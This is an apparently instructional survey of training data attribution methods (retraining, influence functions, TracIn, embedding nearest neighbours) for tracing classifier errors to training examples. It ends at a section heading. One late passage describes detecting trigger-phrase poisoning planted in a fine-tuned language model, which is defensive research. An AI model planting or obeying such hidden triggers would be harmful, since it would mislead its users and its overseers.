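# Tracing a classifier's wrong predictions to its training data: embedding similarity, influence functions and gradient dot products

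## What it means to trace a wrong prediction to training examples

Training data attribution studies how individual training examples affect a model's predictions, and one of its main uses is to explain mistakes. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, learns by adjusting numbers called parameters until its outputs fit labelled examples. The parameters are hard to interpret, but when the classifier gets a new example wrong, a person can read a training example and act on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists the options: correct a wrong label, drop an example whose label is close to random, or add examples where the training data have no good ones.

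### The hospital readmission case

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used logistic regression, a simple classifier with one coefficient per input feature, to predict whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Their data covered about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features for each. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of those had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The model trained on the altered data misclassified many of the children in the test set.

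Someone who did not know about the deletion would probably look at the coefficients first, since a feature with a large coefficient weighs heavily in the prediction. This did not help, because 14 of the model's 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

Koh and Liang then picked at random one child whom the model had misclassified, and computed an influence score for every training patient, which estimates how much that patient had raised or lowered the model's error on this child. Each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The one who had not returned to hospital had pushed the model towards the right answer, and the other three had pushed it away. With a further calculation, they traced a good part of these scores to the child feature.

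This test favors the method, since Koh and Liang planted the fault themselves and report the scores for only one misclassified child. Still, the scores identified four patients out of 20,000, which the coefficients could not do.

In this case, the *training set* is the 20,000 patients with their known outcomes. The *loss* is a number for how badly the model predicts one example's true label, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss as small as possible. The misclassified child is the *query example*. Training examples that lower the query's loss at its true label are *helpful*, and those that raise it are *harmful*; some papers call them proponents and opponents. Of the four children, one was helpful and three were harmful. A harmful example need not be faulty, and nothing was wrong with those three children's records. The error came from the 20 missing examples, which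 cannot get scores. Later sections cover the different causes of errors.

The *gradient* of an example is the vector of derivatives of its loss with respect to the parameters. It gives the direction and strength with which that example pulls on the model. For logistic regression it has a short form,

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,y\,x,$$

where $x$ is the vector of features, $y$ is the label written as +1 or −1, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label. A patient whom the model already predicts correctly and with confidence has $p$ near 1, and so hardly pulls at all. And if the child feature is 1 for children and 0 for everyone else, adults exert no pull on its coefficient. Four patients set it almost alone. This probably explains much of the gap between the children and everyone else. Koh and Liang make the general point that an example has more influence when its gradient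 points in a direction in which the training data vary little, because moving the parameters that way costs the other examples little.

Logistic regression works directly on the features it receives, whereas a neural network first transforms its input through a series of layers. An input's *embedding* is the vector that the network computes at a hidden layer, usually the last one before the output. Two images can differ in nearly every pixel and still have embeddings that are close together.

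### Leave-one-out retraining

To ask whether a training example contributed to an error is to ask what the model would have predicted without it. The direct way to find out is to take the example away and train again. This is *leave-one-out retraining*, and it gives the effect of a training example $z_j$ on a query $z$ as

$$\Delta(z_j, z) = L(z;\theta_{-j}) - L(z;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters learned from the full training set and $\theta_{-j}$ for those learned without $z_j$. If the query's loss goes up when the example goes away, the value is positive and the example was helpful. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call this the "conceptual gold standard", and it is easy to see why. The definition needs no theory of how the model works, and a layperson can follow it.

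The obstacle is computation, because scoring a training set of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs. For the hospital data, that means about 20,001 logistic regressions, which is feasible, but for a large neural network even a few runs may be impractical. Researchers who do retrain therefore work on a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution for large models, used only 1,024 training sequences of Wikipedia text in one experiment and tested the removal of 50 of them. With 50 repetitions to average out chance, this took 2,550 training runs. Testing all 1,024 in the same way would have taken more than 51,000.

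One shortcut is to take the trained model and train it a little longer without the example, as Koh and Liang did for one of their neural networks. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the result may partly reflect the extra training, especially if the network had not finished learning.

Even with unlimited computing power, leave-one-out retraining would mislead in two common situations. One is redundancy. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a training set can contain a cluster of similar examples where removing any one changes the model little but removing them all changes it a great deal. The hospital data come close to this. If one of the three children who returned were removed, two of the remaining three children would still be ones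 who returned, so the model would probably make the same mistake. An analyst who removed only one example at a time might then conclude that none of the three contributed to it.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how strong this effect can be. They took 1,500 question-and-answer records, of which 1,000 were unique and 500 formed groups of five that differed from one another by a word or so. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of the records. For each record, they then compared the average loss of the models trained on it with that of the models trained without it. The difference averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.495, about a third as much, for records with near-duplicates. Yet the models had learned the near-duplicated records better, and their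 answers on those records overlapped with the true text about five times as much, by a standard measure of overlap. Each near-duplicate looked less important because the models could learn almost the same text from the others in its group. In true leave-one-out retraining, all four of the others would always be present, so the difference would presumably be even smaller.

The same thing happens in ordinary image data. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They found an image whose near-duplicate affected the prediction on it about as much as the image itself did (0.6681 against 0.6680). Removing whole groups of training examples avoids the problem in principle, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

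The other difficulty is that training involves chance. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and is trained on its data in random order, so two runs on identical data give two different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. If that distribution is wide, the difference between a model trained with the example and one trained without it may be due entirely to chance.

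Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested this on image sets small enough to check every pair of training and test images. They trained small networks from ten random starting points, kept five late copies from each run, and asked whether the effect of removing a training image was distinguishable from zero. Mostly it was not. The p-value averaged 0.331 for 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 for 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, above the conventional 0.05 threshold for a detectable effect. When they fixed the starting point and varied only the order of the data, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the random start was the larger source of noise. A minority of pairs showed a stable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those pairs.

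Those networks were very small, but newer results from larger ones are similar, at least for images. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained an image network from scratch on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, 40 times on each half. They compared how much the network's output on a test image varied between runs on the same half with how much it varied between halves. For the median test image, chance accounted for 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of data, even though two random halves share only about half their images, so switching halves changes the training set far more than removing a single photograph does. The ratio was much lower for two language models, 0.19 and 0.39, possibly because both started from pretrained parameters, which removes most of the randomness in the starting point.

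Averaging over many runs reduces the noise slowly. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, reports that the number of models needed to measure one training example's influence grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The experiment in *LoRIF* reduced the noise by pairing each model trained without an example with one trained on all the data. Both started with the same parameters and used the same data order, so they differed as little as possible apart from the missing example.

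Averaging over training runs can also hide a training point's effect. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary widely between runs. By the usual definition, that point has little influence, but it might matter to anyone relying on a single trained model.

This affects how well leave-one-out retraining can serve as a benchmark for methods that need less computation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, compared nine such methods with it. All nine agreed with retraining better than random scores would on logistic regression, but none did on neural networks. Six of the nine did beat random scores on neural networks when the test was to predict the effect of training on different subsets of the data, where the signal is larger, so the poor results seem to be partly due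 to the benchmark. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, go further and deny that leave-one-out retraining is a gold standard. They argue that a network with limited memory relies on patterns that many examples share, so removing even an exact copy of the query may not change its prediction much. That seems to be a good reason not to rank examples by single removals in a network. It is a weaker objection to asking what the model would have done with different data, because one can also ask that about groups of examples and about averages over runs.

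### Resemblance and cause

In practice people use scores that they can compute without retraining for each example. Three families of them are in common use:

- Nearest-neighbour methods rank training examples by embedding similarity, that is, by how close their embeddings lie to the query's.
- Influence functions combine the gradients of the query and the training example with an approximate inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss, to estimate how the query's loss would change if the example's weight changed slightly and the model were fitted again.
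- Gradient dot products, of which TracIn is the best known, estimate how much a training step on the example lowers or raises the query's loss, often summed over copies of the model saved during training.

Influence functions and gradient dot products are meant to estimate how training on an example affected a prediction. Embedding similarity measures only how closely a finished model's representation of an example resembles its representation of the query, a difference that people who use it sometimes overlook. Whether an example caused an error depends on what the model would have predicted if it had been trained on different data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves training texts that the model represents much as it represents its own output. The paper explicitly makes no claim that these texts influenced the output, since that would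 require estimating the effect of retraining.

Similarity and influence often go together. Mucsányi and colleagues expect the most influential training images to look like the query, and for some models they do. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish and examined one photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. The first was a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel. Training images farther from the photograph had less influence on the prediction, and nearby fish were mostly helpful while nearby dogs were mostly harmful. The second, built on a large pretrained network called Inception, did not show this pattern. Both dogs and fish could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs that the network represented very differently from the fish. This is to be expected if, as K and Søgaard argue, examples of one class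 can help a model learn another by contrast, as pictures without cats help it learn what a cat is.

Training examples from the query's own class can be harmful too. Koh and Liang also trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and took a 7 as the query. Pixel values are never negative, so a score built from pixel overlap and labels counts every training 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful. The influence scores marked many 7s as harmful because they were drawn so differently from the query that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7. Pixel overlap also overrated many images that barely affected the model because it already classified them easily. The influence scores are estimates, not retraining results, but Koh and Liang found that such estimates closely matched retraining for logistic regression on the same kind of digits.

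Similarity can be interpreted as an effect of training, though the interpretation is strained. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) proves that feature similarity equals, up to a constant factor, the effect of a single update on an artificial loss. That update depends only on the training example's features, not on its label or the loss the model was actually trained on. Two copies of the same photograph, one labelled correctly and the other wrongly, are therefore equally similar to any query, even when one helps the model and the other harms it.

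## Deciding what to measure before computing any score

Two people who ask which training examples caused a wrong prediction may have different questions in mind. One may want to know what would happen if they deleted an example and trained again from scratch, the other what one more training step on that example would do. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* breaks such a question into three choices:

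- the *behaviour measure*, a single number that stands for the prediction, such as the query's loss
- the change to the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight
- the training process that follows the change, such as full retraining or a single update

Once these are fixed, the influence of a training example $z_j$ on a query $z$ is

$$I(z_j,z)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(z;\theta'_j)-B(z;\theta)\big],$$

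where $B$ is the behaviour measure, $\theta$ stands for the actual model's parameters and $\theta'_j$ for those that the training process would produce after the change. The expectation averages over chance in training. Leave-one-out retraining fixes only the change (removal) and the process (retraining), and works with any behaviour measure.

Most methods come with the three choices built in, so it is easy to make them without noticing. The paper assigns them as follows:

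| Method | Behaviour measure | Change to the training example | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | A linear output for the query | Add an artificial loss that ignores the label | One update |
| Gradient dot product at one checkpoint | Query loss | More weight | One update |
| TracIn and similar methods | Query loss | More weight | Updates summed over the training run |
| Influence functions | Query loss | Infinitesimally more weight | Refitting near the current parameters |
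| Leave-one-out retraining | Any measure | Removal | Retraining |

The query loss in the middle rows can be replaced with any differentiable number, though *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier work uses the loss. The gradient of the new number at the query replaces the gradient of the loss, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. *TracIn* (Liu and Pruthi, 2021) suggests using the model's prediction score when the query has no label.

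### The true label or the predicted label

A misclassified query has a higher loss at its true label than at the label the model predicted. Attributing the true-label loss means looking for what kept the model from the right answer, while attributing the predicted-label loss means looking for what supports the answer it gave.

Papers differ on which label to use. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses the true label. In one of its examples, a small network classified a handwritten 4 as a 2. Of the ten most influential training images, six were 2s that resembled the misclassified 4 and raised its loss, and three were 4s that lowered it. That paper gives harmful examples positive scores. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TracIn, gives positive scores to helpful examples, so it is worth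 checking a program's sign convention before reading its output.

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) instead pair the query with its predicted label, because they want to justify a prediction by showing similar examples of the same class. One of their tests requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the predicted class. For the misclassified 4, a method that passes this test puts a 2 at the top. Someone who expected the top images to have pushed the model towards the right answer would read the ranking backwards. Pruthi and colleagues describe a similar problem with an older method, representer points, which explains the prediction score and not the loss. Its "excitatory" examples are helpful when the prediction is right and harmful when it is wrong.

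In a model with two classes, the choice of label affects only the sign and size of the scores. Such a model needs a single *logit* $f$, a raw score that it converts into the probability $p$ of class 1. If the label $y$ is 0 or 1, the gradient of the query's loss is

$$\nabla L=(p-y)\,\nabla f.$$

Suppose the true label is 1 and the model gives $p=0.2$, so it wrongly predicts class 0. The gradient of the loss is $-0.8\,\nabla f$ at the true label and $0.2\,\nabla f$ at the predicted one. Gradient dot products and influence functions both combine this gradient with quantities that do not depend on the query's label. Switching from the true label to the predicted one therefore multiplies every score by −1/4, which reverses the ranking. The ranking also reverses if the scores come from exactly retraining a single model, since any change that lowers one of the two losses raises the other. It may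 not reverse exactly if the scores are averaged over several training runs, because the two losses do not change in proportion.

It can also fail when a method adds up scores over several checkpoints, because $p$ changes during training. Suppose the query's $p$ was 0.5 at an early checkpoint and 0.1 at a late one, with equal learning rates. Training example A pushed the query's logit up by one unit at the early checkpoint only, and example B did so at the late checkpoint only. With the true-label loss, each push is weighted by $1-p$, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.9. With the predicted-label loss, the weight is $-p$, so A scores −0.5 and B scores −0.1. B ranks above A under both losses, because the true-label loss gives most weight to the checkpoints where the model was most wrong about the query and the predicted-label loss does the reverse.

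With three or more classes, the reversal can fail even at a single checkpoint. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) gives the gradient for the last layer's weights as the query's embedding multiplied by the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Those derivatives are the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the label. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for fox. The derivatives, in that order, are (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3) at the true label and (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) at the predicted label. Only the fox entry keeps its sign. If training on a photograph of a fox raises the query's fox logit by 0.1 and leaves the other two unchanged, both losses rise by about 0.03, so that photograph is harmful whichever label one uses.

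Training examples from a third class can also help. Liu and Pruthi describe a test photograph that shows both a zucchini and a seatbelt. One of the helpful training images was labeled "sunglasses" but also showed a seatbelt, and they explain that it taught the model to better distinguish zucchini from seatbelts.

The loss at the true label seems the better default for tracing mistakes. It separates the training examples that pushed the model towards the right answer from those that pushed it away, and both groups can suggest a repair. Pruthi and colleagues examined a photograph of a microphone that a network had classified as a band-aid. The most helpful training images showed microphones of a different style, and the researchers suggested that adding more images like the misclassified one might fix the error.

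### Loss, logit or margin

A classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, so a wrong prediction means another class had a larger logit than the true one. The loss reflects this only indirectly. Three other measures use the logits more directly, and they differ in how they treat the competing classes.

The *true-class logit*, $f_t$, is the raw score for "cat" alone, so it doesn't capture changes in the competing classes' scores. A training example that raised the dog logit but left the cat logit unchanged gets a score of zero, even if it caused the error. An example that raised all the logits equally counts as helpful, although it changed none of the probabilities.

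The two margins compare the true class with its competitors:

$$\text{soft margin}=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},\qquad \text{hard margin}=f_t-\max_{i\neq t} f_i,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the true class.

The soft margin is the log of the ratio between the true class's probability and the combined probability of all the other classes. For the cat photograph it is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses it as the measure for classifiers and shows that the loss equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the soft margin. The loss therefore falls whenever the soft margin rises. If one computes the effects exactly on a single model, the two measures must rank training examples identically for any one query. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also uses the soft margin, with its sign reversed, for all its classifiers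 except a language model, and notes that some measures work better than others in practice.

The loss gradient is $-(1-p_t)$ times the soft-margin gradient, so it nearly vanishes when the model is confident and right. This matters less for a misclassified query, where $p_t$ is at most 0.5 and the factor $1-p_t$ is therefore at least 0.5. The factor still varies between checkpoints, so a sum over checkpoints can rank training examples differently for the loss than for the soft margin.

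The hard margin compares the true class with its strongest competitor, which for a misclassified query is the predicted class. It suits the question of what made the model prefer "dog" to "cat". For the photograph it is log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92. It is the only one of these measures whose sign always shows whether the prediction is wrong. The soft margin can be negative for a correct prediction, for example when the true class has a probability of 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each. With the hard margin, however, a training example that affects only the fox logit gets a score of zero, even though "fox" may become the prediction if correcting the data lowers the probability of "dog" far enough.

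For a misclassified query, the hard margin equals the loss at the predicted label minus the loss at the true label, because the terms shared by the two losses cancel out. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, use the same kind of contrast for generated text. They planted errors in a set of news summaries, for instance by replacing "London" with "Belfast" in 1,234 of them, and then used five of the trained model's mistakes to try to find those summaries. Their full method scored 96.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 17.7 without the contrast.

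With two classes, the contrast is unnecessary, because a higher probability for the right answer must mean a lower one for the wrong answer. Ladhak and colleagues apply this reasoning to classifiers with few classes, but with three, the probability of "cat" could rise at the expense of "fox" while "dog" remained the most probable. The problem probably grows with the number of possible answers, and a language model has very many. Even for language models, the contrast is not always needed. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores could find the training sentences behind four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. For the facts and two of the patterns, scores for the correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking as the contrast, but for the other two patterns the contrast was essential.

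### How much the choices change the ranking

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* reports an experiment with a model simple enough for near-exact calculation, a ten-class logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A penalty on large coefficients gives this model a single best set of parameters, so unfinished training and random starting points do not affect the results. The model was trained on 20,000 pictures, and the experiment ranked 1,000 candidate training pictures for each of 1,000 queries, with three repetitions. It varied one choice at a time and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and by the overlap between their top 5%, which would be about 5% by chance.

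| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Loss and true-class logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Removal and a very small added weight | 0.980 | 94% |
| Removal and a weight 10,000 times larger | 0.771 | 59% |
| One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| One training step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 38% |

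The loss and the soft margin necessarily give the same order. The true-class logit gives a quite different one, presumably because it ignores how training examples affect the competing classes. The experiment covers queries in general, so the figures might differ for misclassified queries alone.

The largest gap by far is between a single training step and the inverse-Hessian response, which estimates how the model would change if it could settle at a new optimum. A training step moves the parameters directly along the example's gradient. During refitting, all the other examples counteract the change, so the parameters move relatively further in directions where the training data vary little, as with the hospital model's coefficient for children. The two rankings are almost unrelated overall, yet they share 38% of the pictures in their top 5%.

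Neither ranking is wrong, because they answer different questions. Anyone who plans to delete examples and retrain has reason to prefer a score that assumes refitting. A score built from training steps is better for explaining what happened during the actual training run. Pruthi and colleagues argue for studying the actual run, partly because removing one example at a time understates the effect of near-copies.

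A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for the behaviour measure and the training process. The loss ranking had a τ of 0.944 with the hard margin and 0.501 with the logit, and one step had a τ of 0.058 with the inverse-Hessian response. But removal and added weight had a τ close to zero, and their scores had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of the candidates, whereas unrelated scores would match about half the time. The experiment refitted the network from its current parameters, so both procedures may mostly have trained it further and moved the query's loss in the same direction. Because removal scores have their sign reversed, the two scores would then have opposite signs for almost every candidate. If so, this result is weak evidence of how removal differs from added weight.

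### Different questions and inaccurate estimates

Two methods can also disagree because one estimates its own quantity badly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* calls this *approximation error* and measures it by holding all three choices fixed. For a single training step on FashionMNIST, it compares the usual first-order estimate with the exact effect of the step. As the step grew, agreement fell for the loss and the hard margin but stayed high for the logit, which in logistic regression is a linear function of the parameters. The inverse-Hessian estimate also agreed less well with actual refitting as the added weight grew.

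A low correlation between TracIn and influence functions therefore does not show that either is inaccurate. If two methods share all three choices and still disagree, at least one must be inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Testing influence functions for the hard margin requires changing an example's weight slightly, refitting the model and measuring the hard margin again.

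The paper argues that differences between questions are a more fundamental source of disagreement than approximation error. The FashionMNIST results support this for logistic regression, where accurate reference values are available. The claim is much harder to check for large networks, because the reference values are noisy and take a lot of compute. No measure is a safe default, since the best one differed from method to method in the paper's tests on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images.

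## Nearest neighbours in embedding space

A simple way to look for the training examples behind an error is to find those that the network represents most like the query. The idea is older than modern deep learning. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, credit it to Rich Caruana and colleagues, who proposed "case-based explanation" in 1999: to explain a small neural network's prediction, compare its internal representation of the new case with its representations of the training cases. The procedure has changed little since:

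1. Choose a hidden layer of the trained network.
2. Run every training example through the network once, and store its vector at that layer together with its label.
3. Index the vectors so that a program can search them quickly.
4. Run the query through the network and retrieve the k training examples whose vectors are closest to the query's.
5. Compare their labels with the query's true label and with the predicted one, and look at the examples themselves.

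Nearest-neighbour search needs no gradients or retraining, and the stored vectors can be reused for every later query. For 50,000 images with 512 numbers each, the vectors take up about 100 megabytes. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) reports that its version was about 300 times as fast as influence functions on fewer than 2,000 examples, with a wider gap on larger sets. When there are too many vectors to compare one by one, approximate methods help. Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket, so the search only compares the query with the vectors in its own bucket.

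### Choosing a layer and a metric

Most people use the last hidden layer, because the network's decision is a linear function of it. If $h$ is the embedding there, the logit for class $c$ is $w_c\cdot h+b_c$, so the logits of two inputs with embeddings $h$ and $h'$ differ by at most

$$\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h-h'\rVert .$$

Two inputs that are close enough at this layer must get nearly the same prediction, however different they look. Closeness at an earlier layer guarantees much less, because later layers can still increase the distance between the two vectors.

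Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, took 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, found each image's nearest training image at several layers of the network, and checked whether the neighbour's label matched the network's prediction for the test image. On CIFAR-10 the share of matches rose from 33% at the first layer to 88% at the last, and on handwritten digits it rose from 96.2% to 99.8%. Rajani and colleagues, working with text, also got their best results from the last layer.

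If the nearest neighbours in a layer's embedding space reproduce the network's decisions, they also reproduce its mistakes. The neighbours of a misclassified query will therefore usually carry the predicted label, so their labels add little to the prediction itself. To learn about the error, one can instead examine what the content of these neighbours has in common with the query.

Earlier layers may help here. Papernot and McDaniel search every layer for neighbours, and argue that whenever a network is wrong, some layer must have moved the query from its true class towards the wrong one. If the neighbours come from the true class in early layers and from the predicted class in later ones, the change shows roughly where that happened. But this assumes that the query starts out among its own class. At the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, two thirds of the nearest neighbours had labels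 that differed from the prediction, and many of them were probably pictures with similar colours.

Euclidean distance can be used directly in the bound above, but a few coordinates with a wide spread can dominate the distance. Rajani and colleagues therefore subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation before measuring distance. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. In a network whose last layer has no constant terms $b_c$, doubling an embedding doubles every logit, which makes the prediction more confident without changing the class. Cosine similarity therefore groups inputs that such a network assigns to the same class with different degrees of confidence.

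With the dot product, a training example can score higher because its vector is longer, even if it is farther from the query. For a query at (1, 1), a training example at the same point scores 2, while one at (5, 0) scores 5. The same few long vectors can therefore rank first for many unrelated queries. Hanawa and colleagues found that the top-ranked example belonged to the predicted class much less often with the dot product than with the other two metrics.

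### What the neighbours of errors have shown

Papernot and McDaniel examined a known mistake in which an image network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Other researchers had presented it as a case of bias related to skin colour. The ten nearest training images in the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball similar in colour to the football in the air near the top of the picture. Papernot and McDaniel suspected that the ball also mattered, so they cropped it out. The prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest training images now showed white tennis players dressed in white on green lawns.

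The neighbours suggested the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from the crop, because changing the input changed the prediction. The neighbours came only from the predicted class, so they could not show whether images of another class lay closer.

Rajani and colleagues studied natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the language model BERT on 1,666 such pairs. One sentence described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air. BERT wrongly decided that this contradicted the statement that his feet were not touching the ground. The four nearest training pairs were about boxers, a woman drinking from a bottle, a woman with dogs and a woman running. All four were labelled as contradictions and mentioned colours. LIME, a separate method that estimates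 how much each word contributes to a prediction, also gave the colour words a high weight.

BERT classified this pair correctly after training on a larger set that included pairs people had minimally edited to change their labels. The neighbours of its new errors then revealed a different shortcut, which was to predict "contradiction" when a pair contained the word "not". "Not" occurred in about 37% of the original training pairs and 60% of the enlarged set, and accuracy fell by 10% on pairs with a negation whose correct label was "implies". In both cases a person had to notice the pattern, because a neighbour search returns examples but doesn't identify which of their shared features the network uses.

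Rajani and colleagues changed 10% of the 1,666 training labels to test whether neighbours could expose the wrong ones. For each example in a separate development set, they compared BERT's prediction with the label of the nearest training example, and flagged the training example if the two differed. Of the flagged examples, 84% had wrong labels, and the procedure found 73% of all the labels they had changed. Ranking the training data by loss, a common alternative, required going through about 65% of it to do as well. The procedure used thousands of development examples, so it is a way to audit a dataset. The neighbours of one misclassified query would cover only a small part of the training data.

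A query's nearest neighbours sometimes have the correct label even when the network's prediction is wrong. When a model's confidence was below a threshold, Rajani and colleagues replaced its prediction with a vote among the query's neighbours, weighted by distance. This raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, from 44.4% to 47.9% on a set of deliberately difficult pairs, but made no difference on the ordinary test set. When the neighbours of a misclassified query have its true label, the training data probably contained the information needed to classify it correctly, and the error may come from how the output layer separates the classes.

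### When the training data contain nothing relevant

A search for ten neighbours returns ten, even if the network has never seen anything like the query. Papernot and McDaniel offer a check. They take the 75 nearest neighbours at every layer and count how many have a label other than a candidate label $j$:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\big|\{\,i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\,\}\big|,$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. They then compare this count with the counts for several hundred held-out examples at their true labels. The share of held-out examples with a count at least as high is the label's support, and the support of the best label is the prediction's *credibility*. Suppose a network has four layers, and 120 of the query's 300 neighbours disagree with even the best label. If only 3% of the held-out examples have that many disagreements,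 the credibility is 3%.

On images that did not belong to the task, credibility was much lower than the network's own confidence. A digit classifier shown letters had an average confidence of 33% and an average credibility of 6%. For a house-number classifier shown CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 52% and 15%. A misclassified query with low credibility may therefore point to a gap in the training data. But credibility depends only on the neighbours' labels, so a strange input would still score well if its neighbours were all distant but shared one label. It therefore helps to look at the distances too.

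High credibility can also help find errors in the test labels. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images with high credibility for a class other than the recorded one, and found a handwritten 4 recorded as a 9 and a house-number 5 recorded as a 1. The model had classified both correctly. One should therefore check the test label before tracing an apparent mistake to the training data.

### The missing label

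As mentioned earlier, embedding similarity ignores the training example's label and loss. This is its main weakness, and a single training step shows what it leaves out. Suppose the step uses training example $k$, has learning rate $\eta$ and changes only the weights of the output layer. It changes the query's logits by

$$\Delta f(q)=\eta\,\langle h_k,h_q\rangle\,(e_{y_k}-p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the vector of probabilities that the model gives to example $k$, and $e_{y_k}$ has a 1 at that example's label and 0 elsewhere. The dot product of the embeddings sets how strongly the example can affect the query. The bracket sets the direction, and it shrinks to nothing when the model already fits the example. Embedding similarity keeps the dot product, or something close to it, and drops the bracket.

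In the earlier example, a classifier gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for fox. A training image with exactly the same embedding has the same similarity score whatever its label, but its effect on the query's loss depends on that label. If its label is "cat", the bracket is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3), and the query's loss at its true label falls by about 0.98 in units of $\eta\langle h_k,h_q\rangle$. If its label is "dog", the bracket is (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3) and the loss rises by 0.32.

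People normally look at neighbours together with their labels. Someone who sees a close neighbour labelled "dog" will suspect that it pushed the model towards "dog", and will usually be right. The mislabelling experiment by Rajani and colleagues worked because it used the neighbours' labels, while in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* similarity alone was close to random at finding mislabelled images.

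With two classes, the label does settle the direction of this last-layer push, as long as the dot product is positive. With more classes, it may not. A training image labelled "fox" with the same probabilities as the query would raise the query's loss by 0.12. Another image labelled "fox", to which the model gives 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for fox, would lower it by 0.16, because training on that image also makes "dog" less likely for the query. The label also doesn't show whether the model already fits an example so well that its push is tiny.

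*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* reports a test on Qwen3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. In 500 harmful examples, a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context with a wrong answer, and in 500 harmless ones, the same kind of phrase appeared in a different context with the right answer. Similarity to a triggered error ranked the harmful examples well above chance, but it also selected the harmless ones about twice as often as random selection did (21% against 10%). TracIn, applied to the logit of the answer, selected almost none of the harmless examples. The ranking of methods varied between models, and on Llama-3.1-8B similarity was better than TracIn at finding the harmful examples.

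Embedding similarity also relies on the final checkpoint. If a network has memorised a cat photograph labelled "dog", it has probably moved the photograph's embedding towards those of dogs and away from those of the cats it resembles. Other examples may have shaped the network's features early in training but end up far from the query. A search of the final embeddings can miss both the mislabelled photograph and these early examples.

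### Removing the neighbours

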